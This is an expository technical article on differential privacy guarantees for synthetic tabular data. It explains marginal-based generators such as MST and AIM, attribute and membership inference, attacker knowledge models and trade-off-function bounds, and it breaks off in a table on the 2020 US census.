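# Differential Privacy Guarantees and Attribute Inference on Synthetic Data

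## Synthetic data, differential privacy and attribute inference

Synthetic data are artificial records that stand in for real ones. A program called the generator fits a statistical model to a table about real people and draws new rows from that model. The new rows have the same columns and roughly the same patterns as the real table, and the organisation that holds the real table publishes them in its place. According to Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026) in *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge", a type of survey paper in computer security), national statistical agencies, hospital systems and financial firms are considering such releases as a successor to older ways of disguising records.

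Synthetic data can reveal information about real people. A generator may memorise some of its training rows and reproduce them almost unchanged, and even rows that don't copy anyone's record can contain patterns that help someone infer facts about a particular person. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, call it a "common and dangerous misconception" that synthetic data are private by nature. They survey differential privacy (DP) as a remedy, which is a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can change the probability of anything a program outputs. A smaller value of the parameter epsilon (ε) means a stricter limit.

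The values of epsilon in use vary widely. The ONS Data Science Campus' *Synthesising the linked 2011 Census and deaths dataset while preserving its confidentiality*, a report from the UK's Office for National Statistics, gives 1 for its own synthetic census records, 4 for Apple's daily tracking of users' favourite emojis, and 19.61 for the US Census Bureau's 2020 redistricting file. It is less clear what these values mean for a census respondent, and in particular whether epsilon indicates how well a stranger with the released data can guess something hidden about a real person, such as an illness or an income.

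In a hypothetical example, a hospital holds a table of 10,000 patients, with one row per patient and columns for age, sex, postcode, smoking status and a yes/no diagnosis. One patient in ten has the diagnosis. The hospital publishes a synthetic table with the same columns. An attacker who already knows the age, sex and postcode of one patient, a 52-year-old woman, downloads the table to try to find out whether she has the diagnosis. Such known attributes are called quasi-identifiers, and attackers usually find them in public records, voter rolls and social-media profiles.

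### How a generator with a guarantee works

Many DP generators for tables work from marginals. A marginal is a table of counts for every combination of values of a few columns. In the hospital table, the marginal on sex and diagnosis has four cells: women with the diagnosis, women without it, men with it and men without it. Each patient is counted in exactly one cell, so adding or removing a patient changes a single count by one, however many cells the marginal has.

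*Winning the NIST Contest* (McKenna, Miklau and Sheldon, 2021) sets out the general recipe of selecting some marginals, measuring them with noise, and generating rows that agree with the noisy measurements. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran the contest, on DP synthetic data, in 2018. The winning entry relied on a public sample of similar data to select its marginals, and the paper adds a general version, MST, that does not need one.

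In the measurement step, the generator counts the records in each cell and adds to each count a random number drawn from a bell curve. The curve's width (sigma) increases as epsilon decreases. McKenna and colleagues demonstrate this on 1,000 records from the 1940 US census with a sigma of 50.

| Sex | In the labour force | True count | After noise | After fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | blank | 156 | 132 | 125 |
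| Male | no | 65 | 125 | 122 |
| Male | yes | 316 | 244 | 255 |
| Female | blank | 158 | 174 | 166 |
| Female | no | 282 | 318 | 315 |
| Female | yes | 23 | −21 | 0 |

One of the noisy counts is negative, and the counts are also inconsistent: the number of people outside the labour force is about 443 in this marginal but about 458 in a second noisy marginal, on labour force and schooling. The generating step corrects both problems with Private-PGM, a procedure that searches for a single distribution over all the columns whose marginals are as close as possible to the noisy ones. If several distributions fit equally well, it chooses the one with maximum entropy, which is roughly the one that adds no association beyond those the measurements imply. The last column of the table and the synthetic rows both come from the chosen distribution.

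The selection step determines which associations the synthetic data preserves. MST (maximum spanning tree) first measures each column on its own. It then estimates each two-column table as if the columns were unrelated, and scores the pair by how far the estimate is from the real table, so strongly associated columns score high. It adds pairs one at a time until they link all the columns into a tree. Because the scores depend on the real data, always taking the highest would leak information, so MST draws each pair at random with odds that favour high scores. It uses a third of its privacy budget, the total loss that epsilon allows, for selecting pairs and two thirds for measuring.

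With five columns, the tree has four links. Suppose that in the hospital data these links connect age with diagnosis, smoking with diagnosis, sex with smoking, and postcode with age. The release then preserves how diagnosis varies with age, up to noise. It preserves the relationship between postcode and diagnosis only to the extent that age accounts for it. If one postcode has an unusual number of cases for some other reason, such as a polluted site, the release does not include that information, so the attacker cannot use it.

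*AIM* (McKenna, Mullins and colleagues, 2022) follows the same approach but alternates between selecting and measuring. The user supplies a workload, a list of the marginals that matter for the intended analysis. AIM measures single columns and fits a first model. In each round it then looks for the marginal that the current model gets most wrong, after allowing for the noise that measuring it would add and its relevance to the workload. It measures that marginal and refits the model. If a round changes the model very little, AIM halves the noise for the next one, which uses up the privacy budget faster. It uses about 10% of the budget for selecting and 90% for measuring, and stops when the budget runs out. AIM is still a common choice. *PRISMA* (2026), a system for synthetic in-car telemetry, uses it because it performed best in a recent benchmark.

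The ONS release shows the approach at national scale, with MST applied to about 55 million linked census and death records. Nobody on the data-owning side had an intuition for epsilon, so the team explained it in terms of the noise added to counts. ONS already altered published counts below a threshold that could be as high as 10, so the two sides agreed on a sigma of at least 10, which would have allowed an epsilon of up to 6.35. They chose an epsilon of 1, which gave a sigma of about 56 and changed most cells by no more than 110 in either direction. An error of that size hardly matters in a cell that counts half a million people, but it is far larger than the count in a cell of three.

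Other generators, such as the well-known CTGAN, have no such limit. CTGAN trains two neural networks against each other, one to produce rows and the other to distinguish them from real rows, until the synthetic rows pass as real. Nothing in the training bounds the influence of a single patient, so a patient with an unusual record might affect the output a lot or not at all. The ONS team notes that deep-learning generators often include no explicit privacy protection, though versions with DP training exist.

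### What the guarantee promises

Noise protects the woman in the example by obscuring her effect on the cell for women with the diagnosis. Suppose the cell's true count is 600 if she has the diagnosis and 599 if she does not. After noise with a sigma of 50, the generator might record 571 or 640. Each figure is almost equally likely whether or not she has the diagnosis, so little can be inferred about her from either one.

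DP turns this into a requirement on the whole program. Let M be the generator, and let D and D′ be two neighbouring datasets, meaning datasets that differ in one record. M satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The left side is the probability that the output falls in S when the generator runs on D. The right side limits it to exp(ε) times the same probability on D′, plus δ. The factor exp(ε) is about 1.1 for an epsilon of 0.1, about 2.7 for 1, and about 22,000 for 10. Delta (δ) lets the probability exceed the limit set by that factor. Bell-curve noise needs a delta above zero because a few extreme outputs always exceed that limit. Ponomareva and colleagues advise a delta below one divided by the number of people in the data, and the ONS team used one in a hundred million.

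DP is a worst-case guarantee because the inequality must hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, even one that contains an extremely unusual patient, and it makes no assumption about what an attacker knows. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on the definition of "neighbouring", and two definitions are in common use. Under the add-remove definition, D′ is D with one record added or removed. Under replace-one, the two datasets have the same size and differ in the contents of one record.

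Replace-one is the natural comparison for an attacker who knows that a woman is in the table and wants to infer her diagnosis, because the attacker is choosing between two versions of her row. An add-remove guarantee also covers this case, but more weakly, since changing the diagnosis takes two steps, removing her row and adding it back with the other diagnosis. Each step can multiply a probability by exp(ε), so the two together can multiply it by exp(2ε). An add-remove epsilon of 1 therefore amounts to a replace-one epsilon of 2, with a somewhat larger delta. Ponomareva and colleagues describe replace-one guarantees as about twice as strong at the same epsilon. MST and AIM state their guarantees under add-remove. McKenna and colleagues point out in the AIM paper that several other generators, including PrivBayes, use replace-one. Two releases with the same epsilon can therefore differ in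 how strongly they protect a person's diagnosis.

Further processing of a DP output does not weaken the guarantee. If M satisfies (ε, δ)-DP, then so does any procedure that processes M's output without going back to the real data. MST does not use the patients' records after it has its noisy marginals, so fitting the model and drawing any number of rows leave ε unchanged. An attacker who trains a classifier on the release or matches it against a voter roll is also processing the output, so the guarantee holds regardless of their method or computing power.

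### Guessing a hidden attribute

Attribute inference is the attempt to guess a person's hidden attribute from the released data and the person's quasi-identifiers. Golob and colleagues write it as a function that takes the synthetic table and the target's known columns and returns a guess at the hidden ones. They mostly call it "reconstruction", a term some authors reserve for recovering many attributes at once. In the standard attack, the attacker trains an ordinary classifier on the synthetic rows to predict the diagnosis from age, sex and postcode, then applies it to the woman of 52.

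How often such a guess is right means little unless it is compared with a baseline, the rate at which the attacker would guess right without the release. In the hospital table, an attacker who ignores the release and always guesses "no" is right nine times in ten. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a survey of privacy attacks on machine learning, give the extreme case of an attribute that can take only one value, which every attacker infers perfectly without learning anything. The baseline depends on the attacker and the target. If the attacker knows from medical statistics that 30% of women in their fifties have the diagnosis, the best guess about this patient without the release is still "no", but the baseline falls from 90% to 70%.

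Researchers set baselines in different ways. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, represent the attacker's prior beliefs as a probability distribution and use the success of the best single guess under it as the baseline. *Neighborhood Watch* (2026) trains the same kind of classifier twice, once on the synthetic data and once on separate real records, and uses the second classifier's success as the baseline. Annamalai, Gadotti and Rocher (2023), in *A Linear Reconstruction Approach for Attribute Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data*, pick a target whose quasi-identifiers are unique and replace the target's yes/no secret with the result of a coin flip before running the generator. The baseline is then exactly 50%, and general patterns in the population cannot help the attacker,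 because a coin flip is unrelated to age or postcode. Researchers disagree about what should count as a leak, and the right baseline depends on the answer.

Advantage is attack success minus the baseline. If the attacker is right 93% of the time against a baseline of 90%, the advantage is 3 percentage points. Kulynych and colleagues define advantage this way, and the word has this meaning throughout. Salem and colleagues divide the same difference by the room left for improvement (one minus the baseline), which turns those 3 points into 0.3. Golob and colleagues report a "reconstruction advantage" that is a weighted accuracy, without subtracting a baseline. Correct guesses of rare values count more, so always guessing "no" in the hospital example scores 50 out of 100 instead of 90. Figures with the same name may therefore not be comparable across papers.

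Membership inference is a simpler problem, in which the attacker has a person's full record and must decide whether it was in the real data. The answer can itself be sensitive. If the hospital's table covered only patients with one infection, knowing that the woman was in it would reveal her diagnosis. Membership inference is also directly tied to DP, because the tables with and without her are neighbouring datasets, and the definition of DP limits how well anyone can tell such a pair apart. A trade-off function, a curve of the lowest error rates any membership test can achieve, describes that limit in more detail than epsilon does. The link to attribute inference is less direct because the attacker does not have the whole record. It takes some mathematics to get from a limit on membership inference to one on attribute inference.

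### What the attacker knows

Attack experiments differ in what they assume the attacker knows. Houssiau, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *TAPAS*, a toolbox for attacking synthetic data, sort attackers by their knowledge of the generator. A no-box attacker knows nothing about the generator and works from the release. A black-box attacker knows the algorithm and can run it on any dataset. This attacker can generate hundreds of synthetic tables from made-up versions of the hospital data, half with the diagnosis set to "yes" and half with "no", and train a classifier to tell which kind of table the release resembles. A white-box attacker also has the fitted model's parameters. Papers use these labels differently, and Golob and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker who sees only the release and the target's quasi-identifiers.

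*Privacy Auditing Synthetic Data Release through Local Likelihood Attacks* (2025) argues that the no-box attacker is the most realistic, since organisations tend to publish the synthetic rows but not the model. Houssiau and colleagues observe that black-box knowledge is the more common assumption and fits good security practice, which does not rely on keeping an algorithm secret. In experiments, even the no-box attacker usually has some extra information. Many studies provide a reference dataset of similar people, while Annamalai and colleagues instead provide the quasi-identifiers of everyone in the real table, but none of the secret attributes.

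The strong adversary, as Kulynych and colleagues define it, knows how the generator works, has every real record except the target's, and holds some prior beliefs about the missing one. In the hospital example, it has the complete rows of the other 9,999 patients. If the hospital published a count of diagnoses without adding noise, this attacker could subtract the known cases and learn the target's diagnosis.

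Hardly anyone knows as much as the strong adversary is assumed to know. The assumption is useful because a limit on this adversary's success also limits every attacker who knows less, including one who planted some of the records. But it may be too pessimistic. Ponomareva and colleagues concede that the threat may be hypothetical, and that in practice an attacker often has only a single release. Kulynych and colleagues contrast the strong adversary with an average-dataset attacker, who knows what the population looks like but not which people are in the table.

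### Three things "predict" could mean

Asking whether epsilon predicts attribute inference can mean asking any of three questions, and answering one does not settle the others. We test all three below.

Epsilon might be read as setting a cap on how often any attacker can succeed, whatever the method. The hospital could then promise its patients that nobody with the release will guess correctly more often than that. The cap can be valid and still be far higher than any attacker's actual success rate. If a sound attack exceeded it, there would have to be an error in the mathematics or in how the hospital applied it.

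A much stronger claim is that epsilon also predicts how often attacks succeed. If so, someone who knew only that the hospital chose an epsilon of 1 could forecast that an attacker will be right about, say, 91% of the time. For this to work, real attacks would have to come close to the cap, or at least fall a predictable distance below it. Golob and colleagues warn that the DP bound "does not directly specify" the accuracy that an experiment will find. One way to measure the distance between actual attack success and the cap is an audit, which attacks a generator many times to estimate how much it leaks.

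Epsilon does not reliably rank releases by risk, though most people probably read it that way when they compare two products. It sets an upper limit on risk, and a release with a lower limit can still carry more risk. Suppose one hospital releases data at an epsilon of 1 with a generator that keeps the link between age and diagnosis, and another releases data at an epsilon of 5 with a generator that drops it. The attacker may well do better against the first. The two epsilons also do not measure the same thing if one hospital counts neighbours by add-remove and the other by replace-one, or if one protects single rows and the other protects whole patients with several rows each.

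## The case that the guarantee caps every attacker

Supporters of differential privacy argue that a hospital releasing DP synthetic data limits the information any attacker can gain about a patient, whatever method the attacker uses. In *Differential privacy*, a primer for non-technical readers, Wood, Altman and colleagues (2018) describe the protection as provable and as extending to attacks that are "currently unforeseen".

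Older anonymization methods gave no such assurance. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) describes how a Massachusetts agency released the health records of state employees in the mid-1990s, without names, addresses or social security numbers. In 1997 Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, spent $20 on an attack the agency had not considered, matching the records against the voter roll of Cambridge, Massachusetts. Six people in the city had Governor William Weld's birth date. Three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in his zip code, so she could identify his medical records.

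Nobody can list every attack in advance, so a cap on all of them has to follow from the generator's properties alone.

### From the definition to a cap on guessing

Suppose the strong adversary wants to learn the 52-year-old woman's diagnosis and knows everything else in her row. The real table is then either D₁, in which she has the diagnosis, or D₀, in which she does not. These tables differ only in her row, so they are neighbours under the replace-one definition.

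Take a delta of zero for the moment. The attacker's odds are the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no", and Bayes' rule gives the odds after seeing the release:

odds after = odds before × Pr[release | D₁] / Pr[release | D₀]

The release affects only the fraction on the right, not the odds the attacker had before seeing it. DP keeps that fraction between exp(−ε) and exp(ε), so the release can raise or lower the odds by a factor of at most exp(ε). An attacker who starts at 50% has odds of 1, which can rise to at most exp(ε), or a probability of exp(ε)/(exp(ε) + 1).

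If delta is above zero, a few rare releases can shift the odds by more than exp(ε), so the argument has to cover all possible releases together. Any attack on a yes/no secret amounts to a rule that answers "yes" to some releases and "no" to the rest. Let h be the probability that it answers "yes" when the woman has the diagnosis, and c the probability that it answers "no" when she does not. Applying the DP inequality to the "yes" releases, and then to the "no" releases, gives

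h ≤ exp(ε)(1 − c) + δ

c ≤ exp(ε)(1 − h) + δ

Adding these and collecting terms gives (h + c)(exp(ε) + 1) ≤ 2(exp(ε) + δ). With a baseline of 50%, the attacker's success rate is the average of h and c, so

success ≤ (exp(ε) + δ) / (exp(ε) + 1)

*The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) proves that a mechanism satisfies DP exactly when the pair of inequalities holds for all neighbours and all attacks. *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* (Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues, 2020) uses this result to bound h − (1 − c), which it calls membership advantage. At a 50% baseline, membership advantage is twice the advantage defined earlier. At an epsilon of 1, it is at most 46 points, while the attacker's success rises by at most 23 points.

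Delta has little effect here because it raises the cap by at most half its own value, so the table sets it to zero. The last column applies the same odds rule to a rare diagnosis. The attacker initially thinks there is a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99, that the woman has it.

| Epsilon (replace-one) | Odds rise by a factor of at most | Highest success rate from a 50% baseline | Highest belief in "yes" from a 1% prior |
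|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88.1% | 6.9% |
| ln 9 (about 2.2) | 9 | 90% | 8.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

At an epsilon of 1, an attacker who initially gave the diagnosis a 1% chance must still consider it very unlikely. At an epsilon of 10, the guarantee would let the same attacker become almost certain. The rule also covers secrets with more than two values. *Interpreting Epsilon of Differential Privacy in Terms of Advantage in Guessing* (2019) splits the values into two groups, such as incomes above and below some figure, and derives the same limit on the attacker's belief in either group.

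The cap on an attacker's success is an average over all releases and already includes delta, but the cap on belief after one particular release can fail when delta is above zero. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (Kazan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a manager who receives noisy counts of staff answers to the question "Do you feel adequately supported by your manager?" The manager thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain employee answered no. With an epsilon of 0.1 and a delta of zero, that belief must stay between about 48% and 52% after the manager sees the counts. With a delta of one in ten million, the paper shows only that the belief stays in this range with a probability of at least 99%.

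For Gaussian noise, the failures seem to be much rarer than the theory allows. In *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy*, Sørensen, Christensen and colleagues (2026) studied, under replace-one DP, beliefs about whether a person is in the data. Their simulated failure rates were several orders of magnitude below the theoretical limit.

An attacker who knows less than the strong adversary has to average over all the tables that the other 9,999 rows might form. The exp(ε) bound still holds after averaging because the DP inequality holds for each of those tables. This step assumes that the woman's diagnosis tells the attacker nothing about the other rows, which can be false when records are related. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (Kifer, Abowd and colleagues, 2022) avoids any assumption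 about the attacker's knowledge. It compares the attacker's conclusions with those the attacker would have reached if the US Census Bureau had replaced the target's record with a fixed, unrelated one before running the program. The comparison therefore excludes anything the attacker would have concluded from other people's records alone.

### Randomised response reaches the cap

Randomised response, a survey technique that Warner proposed in 1965, shows that the cap cannot be lowered. For each person, the program reports the true yes/no answer with probability p = exp(ε)/(exp(ε) + 1) and the opposite answer otherwise. A reported "yes" is then p/(1 − p) times as likely from someone whose true answer is yes as from someone whose true answer is no. That ratio is exactly exp(ε), as *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) notes, so the program satisfies DP at ε but not at any smaller value. An attacker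 who takes the report as true is right with probability p, which equals the cap.

The version in *Data Analytics with Differential Privacy* (2023) uses two coins. For each record, the data holder flips the first coin and keeps the true answer if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they flip the second coin and record "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. The recorded answer is true three times in four. Epsilon is ln 3, about 1.1, and both the cap and the attacker's success rate are 75%.

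Randomised response is also the worst case more generally. *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy* (2021) cites a proof that a version of it, extended to cover delta, can simulate the output of any (ε, δ)-DP algorithm on two neighbouring datasets. We could therefore reproduce any such algorithm's output by running randomised response on the question "D₁ or D₀?" and processing the answer, which adds no information about the patient. So no one can derive a lower cap for a 50% baseline from epsilon and delta alone.

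Someone who knows which program produced the release may be able to derive a lower cap. Suppose the hospital publishes only the number of women with the diagnosis, plus noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve. At an epsilon of 1, the best attack is to guess "yes" whenever the noisy count is closer to 600 than to 599. It succeeds 69.7% of the time, compared with the guarantee's cap of 73.1%. Kazan and colleagues likewise say that Laplace noise cannot reach their own bounds.

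### What the cap covers

Processing a DP output does not weaken the guarantee, so the cap holds however many synthetic rows the hospital publishes. Kairouz and colleagues prove that no test on a processed output can achieve better error rates than the best test on the original.

The cap also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, because its derivation assumes nothing about an attack except that it takes in the release and returns a guess. Fioretto and colleagues call this "future-proof protection" and argue that Sweeney's attack succeeded because the agency's method lacked this protection.

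The cap also weakens predictably when the hospital releases data more than once. Fioretto and colleagues contrast this with k-anonymity, a rule that every record must share its quasi-identifiers with at least k − 1 others. In their example, a state agency and a credit company each publish a table that hides a woman, Marcia, in a group of four. Only one credit score appears in both groups, so anyone who knows that Marcia is in both tables can work out that her score is 613.

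Under DP, the epsilons of separate releases add up. Two releases, each with an epsilon of 1, have a combined epsilon of 2, which raises the cap on a belief that began at 50% from 73.1% to 88.1%. Kazan and colleagues calculate that, for queries with an epsilon of 0.05 each, this cap passes 80% after 28 queries if the data holder simply adds the epsilons. With an exact formula that Kairouz and colleagues proved, it takes 96 queries, but the cap then holds with 95% probability.

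### Caps near 100%

The mathematics is sound, but a cap is useful only if it is low enough to rule out some attacks. According to *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds* (Pathiraja and Reiter, 2026), the literature recommends an epsilon below 1, but practitioners use larger values. Ponomareva and colleagues consider any epsilon below 10 reasonable. At an epsilon of 10, the cap would allow an attacker with a 50% baseline to be wrong only about once in 22,000 guesses. At 19.61, the epsilon used for the 2020 US redistricting file, it would allow the same attacker to be wrong only about once in 330 million.

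Suppose the hospital lists its 10,000 diagnoses in order of patient number and applies randomised response to each, with an epsilon of 10. On average, fewer than one entry would be wrong. The list is nearly a copy of the confidential column, yet it fully satisfies the guarantee. If synthetic data at an epsilon of 10 protects patients better than this list does, the extra protection comes from the way the generator works and cannot be inferred from the value of epsilon.

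For many generators, the cap is higher than the table gives for their stated epsilon because they define neighbouring datasets differently. MST and AIM use the add-remove definition, so a reader has to double their epsilons before using the table. An MST release with an epsilon of 1 has a cap of about 88%, and one with an epsilon of 5 has a cap of about 99.995%.

### Smaller epsilons and fuller statements

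Defenders of the cap can reply that the hospital should have chosen a smaller epsilon, and the odds rule helps it choose one. Pathiraja and Reiter suggest that an agency first decide how far a release may multiply the attacker's odds. The agency in their example tolerates a tenfold increase if the attacker initially believes that people in the study are much less likely than others to have the condition, but only a doubling if the attacker believes both groups are equally likely to have it. The strictest of these limits determines epsilon. To keep the increase to a doubling, the replace-one epsilon can be at most ln 2, about 0.69, and the add-remove epsilon at most half that.

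Kazan and colleagues set the limit in percentage points instead. In one of their examples, an agency publishes statistics every month and wants a 99% probability that an attacker's belief will rise by no more than 20 points over a year, whatever it was at the start. That requires a total epsilon of 0.81, or about 0.135 for each release.

Values this small reduce accuracy, especially in small datasets. Suppose the hospital uses an epsilon of 0.69 and a delta of one in 100,000 entirely on one marginal, age by diagnosis. The standard formula for bell-curve noise, which Sørensen and colleagues quote, then requires a sigma of about 10. The hospital has 1,000 patients with the diagnosis. If their ages are spread evenly over 80 years, each cell holds about 12 patients, so the noise is nearly as large as the counts. MST has to divide the same budget among several marginals, so its noise would be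 larger still. The UK census team could use an epsilon of 1 because it had 55 million records.

Another reply is that the larger epsilon is correct but summarizes the guarantee poorly. An algorithm that adds Gaussian noise satisfies a whole curve of epsilon and delta pairs. Kifer and colleagues complain that many articles report only one point on that curve, which they compare to "trying to understand an elephant by studying a single hair on its tail".

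The choice of epsilon and delta can make a large difference to the cap. Suppose the hospital publishes one count with bell-curve noise and a sigma of 1. The release satisfies DP with an epsilon of 4.4 and a delta of one in 100,000, which gives a cap of 98.8%. It also satisfies DP with an epsilon of 0 and a delta of 0.383. No hospital would advertise a delta that large, but the same formula then gives a cap of (1 + 0.383)/2, or 69.1%. Both caps are valid, so the lower one applies. An attacker can reach it by guessing whichever possible true count is nearer to the published one.

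The full trade-off curve can therefore show that a guarantee is meaningful even when its epsilon alone suggests otherwise. For the state-level 2020 census data, with an epsilon of 10.6, a standard analysis allows an attacker an advantage of more than 99 points. Kulynych and colleagues use the full curve to lower this bound to 52 points. If an organisation publishes only its epsilon and delta, outsiders can calculate only the higher bound.

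## The case for recalculating the cap from the attacker's starting knowledge

Kulynych and colleagues accept the mathematics of the cap but object to how people convert a published epsilon into a risk figure. The calculation uses a single epsilon and delta, which leave out most of what the noise does, and it assumes the attacker starts with a 50% chance of guessing the secret, however hard the secret was to guess before the release. Correcting both problems often gives a much lower cap for the same release.

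Two of the paper's authors explain the point to lay readers in *Making Privacy Guarantees Meaningful in Synthetic Data*, an interview published by SYNTHIA, a European research project on synthetic health data. They say organisations often need an epsilon of 5 to 10 to keep data useful, but standard methods then show a maximum risk of up to 99%, which makes the guarantee look meaningless. They blame "ineffective conversion". In one example with Gaussian noise, the standard method gives a risk of 99%, while their method gives 26%.

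### Trade-off functions

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether the 52-year-old woman's row was in the hospital's table. Any test the attacker runs on the release can raise a false alarm by answering "in" when she was absent, or miss her by answering "out" when she was present. An attacker who always answers "out" has a false-alarm rate of 0% and a miss rate of 100%. One who ignores the release and answers "in" 20% of the time has a false-alarm rate of 20% and a miss rate of 80%.

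A trade-off function f gives, for each false-alarm rate α, the lowest miss rate that any test can reach. A generator satisfies f-DP if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets, no test with false-alarm rate α has a miss rate below f(α). The strongest guarantee is f(α) = 1 − α, the miss rate of random guessing, so a generator with this curve leaks nothing about any one person. A lower curve means weaker protection.

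An (ε, δ) guarantee is equivalent to one such curve:

f(α) = max{0, 1 − δ − exp(ε)·α, exp(−ε)·(1 − δ − α)}

The formula based on epsilon and delta gives the lowest possible miss rate for each false-alarm rate, and its graph consists of straight lines that meet at a sharp corner. If the hospital publishes one count with a sigma of 1, it gets an epsilon of 4.4 at a delta of one in 100,000. For those values, the formula allows a test with a false-alarm rate of 1% to miss as little as 19% of the time. Against the hospital's actual noise, the best such test misses 91% of the time. The gap arises because the formula has to allow for every program with that epsilon and delta, including ones that leak far more than a noisy count.

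Gaussian DP avoids this by using a curve that fits bell-curve noise exactly. Imagine two bell curves of width 1 whose centres are μ (mu) apart. The attacker sees one number and must say which curve it came from. The trade-off function of that problem is

f(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. A generator satisfies Gaussian DP at μ if no attacker can tell neighbouring datasets apart more easily than these two curves. For a count with noise of width sigma, μ is simply 1/sigma. When a program makes several noisy measurements, the squares of their μ values add up, so measurements with a μ of 0.6 and 0.8 have a combined μ of 1.

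### The bound

For any generator that satisfies f-DP, Kulynych and colleagues prove that

success ≤ 1 − f(baseline)

Success here is the probability of a correct guess, averaged over the attacker's prior beliefs and the generator's randomness. Under Gaussian DP the right side becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(baseline) + μ), which converts the baseline to a position on the bell curve, moves that position right by μ, and converts it back to a probability. With a μ of 1, a baseline of 50% moves from position 0 to 1, so the cap is Φ(1), or 84%. A baseline of 10% moves from −1.28 to −0.28, so the cap is 39%.

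| Secret | Baseline | Cap from ε = 4.4, δ = 0.00001 | Cap from μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, both equally likely | 50% | 99.4% | 84.1% |
| Ten equally likely income bands | 10% | 98.9% | 38.9% |
| 10,000 equally likely four-digit codes | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.33% |

Both columns describe the same noisy count. For the income bands, nearly all of the improvement comes from using the right curve. For the four-digit code, even the epsilon-based cap is below 1% because the attacker's initial chance of guessing correctly was so low.

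Baselines below 50% only occur when a secret has more than two possible values. The baseline for the hospital's yes/no diagnosis is 90%.

The proof compares the real release with a reference release that contains nothing about the woman. Under add-remove, the generator produces the reference from the other 9,999 rows. Under replace-one, it uses those rows plus a fixed placeholder. No guessing strategy based on the reference release is right more often than the baseline.

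If her secret is the fourth income band, and the attacker would guess that band from the reference release with probability x, f-DP limits the probability of guessing it from the real release to 1 − f(x). The same holds for the other bands. The attacker's success rate on the real release is the average of these probabilities, weighted by how likely the attacker thought each band was. Since f is convex, the average of 1 − f(x) cannot exceed 1 − f(average x). The average x is the attacker's success rate on the reference release, which is at most the baseline.

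This argument also works for secrets other than a single attribute. Kulynych and colleagues apply it to reconstructing a whole record and to singling out, which means finding a description that fits exactly one person in the data.

### Which baseline

The argument does depend on the strong adversary, who already knows the other 9,999 rows and so cannot learn anything about the population from the reference release, whereas an ordinary attacker can. Suppose an ordinary attacker considers all ten income bands equally likely, and the release shows that 70% of women of the target's age and postcode are in band four. The attacker will then guess correctly about 70% of the time, even if the hospital deleted her row before running the generator. This is well above the 39% in the table, but it does not contradict the theorem, because someone who knew the other rows would have started at 70%, and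 the cap for that baseline is higher. The 39% cap applies only if the attacker's 10% baseline already takes the other rows into account.

Kulynych and colleagues suggest setting the baseline by imagining particular attackers. To guess a patient's HIV status, a marketer who targets nobody in particular might use the rate in the general population, while a journalist who has looked up the patient might use the rate among people with the same demographics. They warn that an organisation could pick an unrealistically low baseline to make its risk look small.

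For high-risk releases, they recommend reporting the largest advantage over all possible baselines, which under Gaussian DP is 2Φ(μ/2) − 1. When μ is 1, this advantage is 38 percentage points and occurs at a baseline of 31%. Standard privacy software can calculate it because it equals the delta that the release satisfies at an epsilon of zero.

### Yes/no secrets and the definition of neighbours

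The general bound can be needlessly high for a yes/no secret. Under replace-one, the tables with and without the woman's diagnosis are neighbours, so the proof can compare them directly and skip the reference release. Let a be the rate at which the attacker wrongly answers "yes". The rate of correct "yes" answers is then at most 1 − f(a). If both answers were equally likely beforehand,

success ≤ ½(1 − a) + ½(1 − f(a))

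When μ is 1, the attacker does best with a false-alarm rate of 31%, so the cap is the 69% already calculated for the noisy count, not 84%. The epsilon formula for yes/no secrets uses the same shortcut, which is why it gives 98.8% for this count while the general bound gives 99.4%.

Under add-remove, the two tables are two steps apart, so a μ of 1 can become a μ of 2. The cap for a 50/50 secret is then Φ(1), or 84%, the same as the general bound, and an attacker can reach it. Suppose the hospital adds 1 for every patient with the diagnosis, subtracts 1 for every patient without it, and publishes the total with Gaussian noise that has a sigma of 1. Adding or removing one patient changes the total by 1, so μ is 1, but changing a patient's diagnosis changes the total by 2. The strong adversary subtracts everyone else's contribution and guesses "yes" if the remainder is positive, which is right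 84% of the time. Kulynych and colleagues conjecture that the general bound is exact in some settings, and this example is one of them.

An ordinary marginal falls between these cases. Changing a diagnosis lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1, which multiplies an add-remove μ by the square root of 2 and makes the cap for a 50/50 secret 76%. A μ of 1 and a baseline of 50% can therefore give a cap of 69%, 76% or 84%, so anyone who quotes a cap has to say which definition of neighbours it is based on.

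The choice matters less for the hospital's real diagnosis, which has a baseline of 90%. The general bound is 98.9%, while the yes/no bound is 90.1% under replace-one and at most 93.0% under add-remove.

### The 2020 census

Kulynych and colleagues took the trade-off function for the state-level 2020 census counts from *The 2020 United States Decennial Census Is More Private* (Su, Su and Wang, 2024). These counts have an epsilon of 10.6 at a delta of one in ten billion. The Census Bureau produces ten sets of counts for each state, such as residents by age or race, and adds whole-number noise that closely follows a bell curve. Su and colleagues assumed add-remove neighbours and a noise variance of 5 for every count. Each set then contributes 1/5 to μ², so μ is about 1.41 for all ten sets together.

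| Method | Largest advantage at any baseline |
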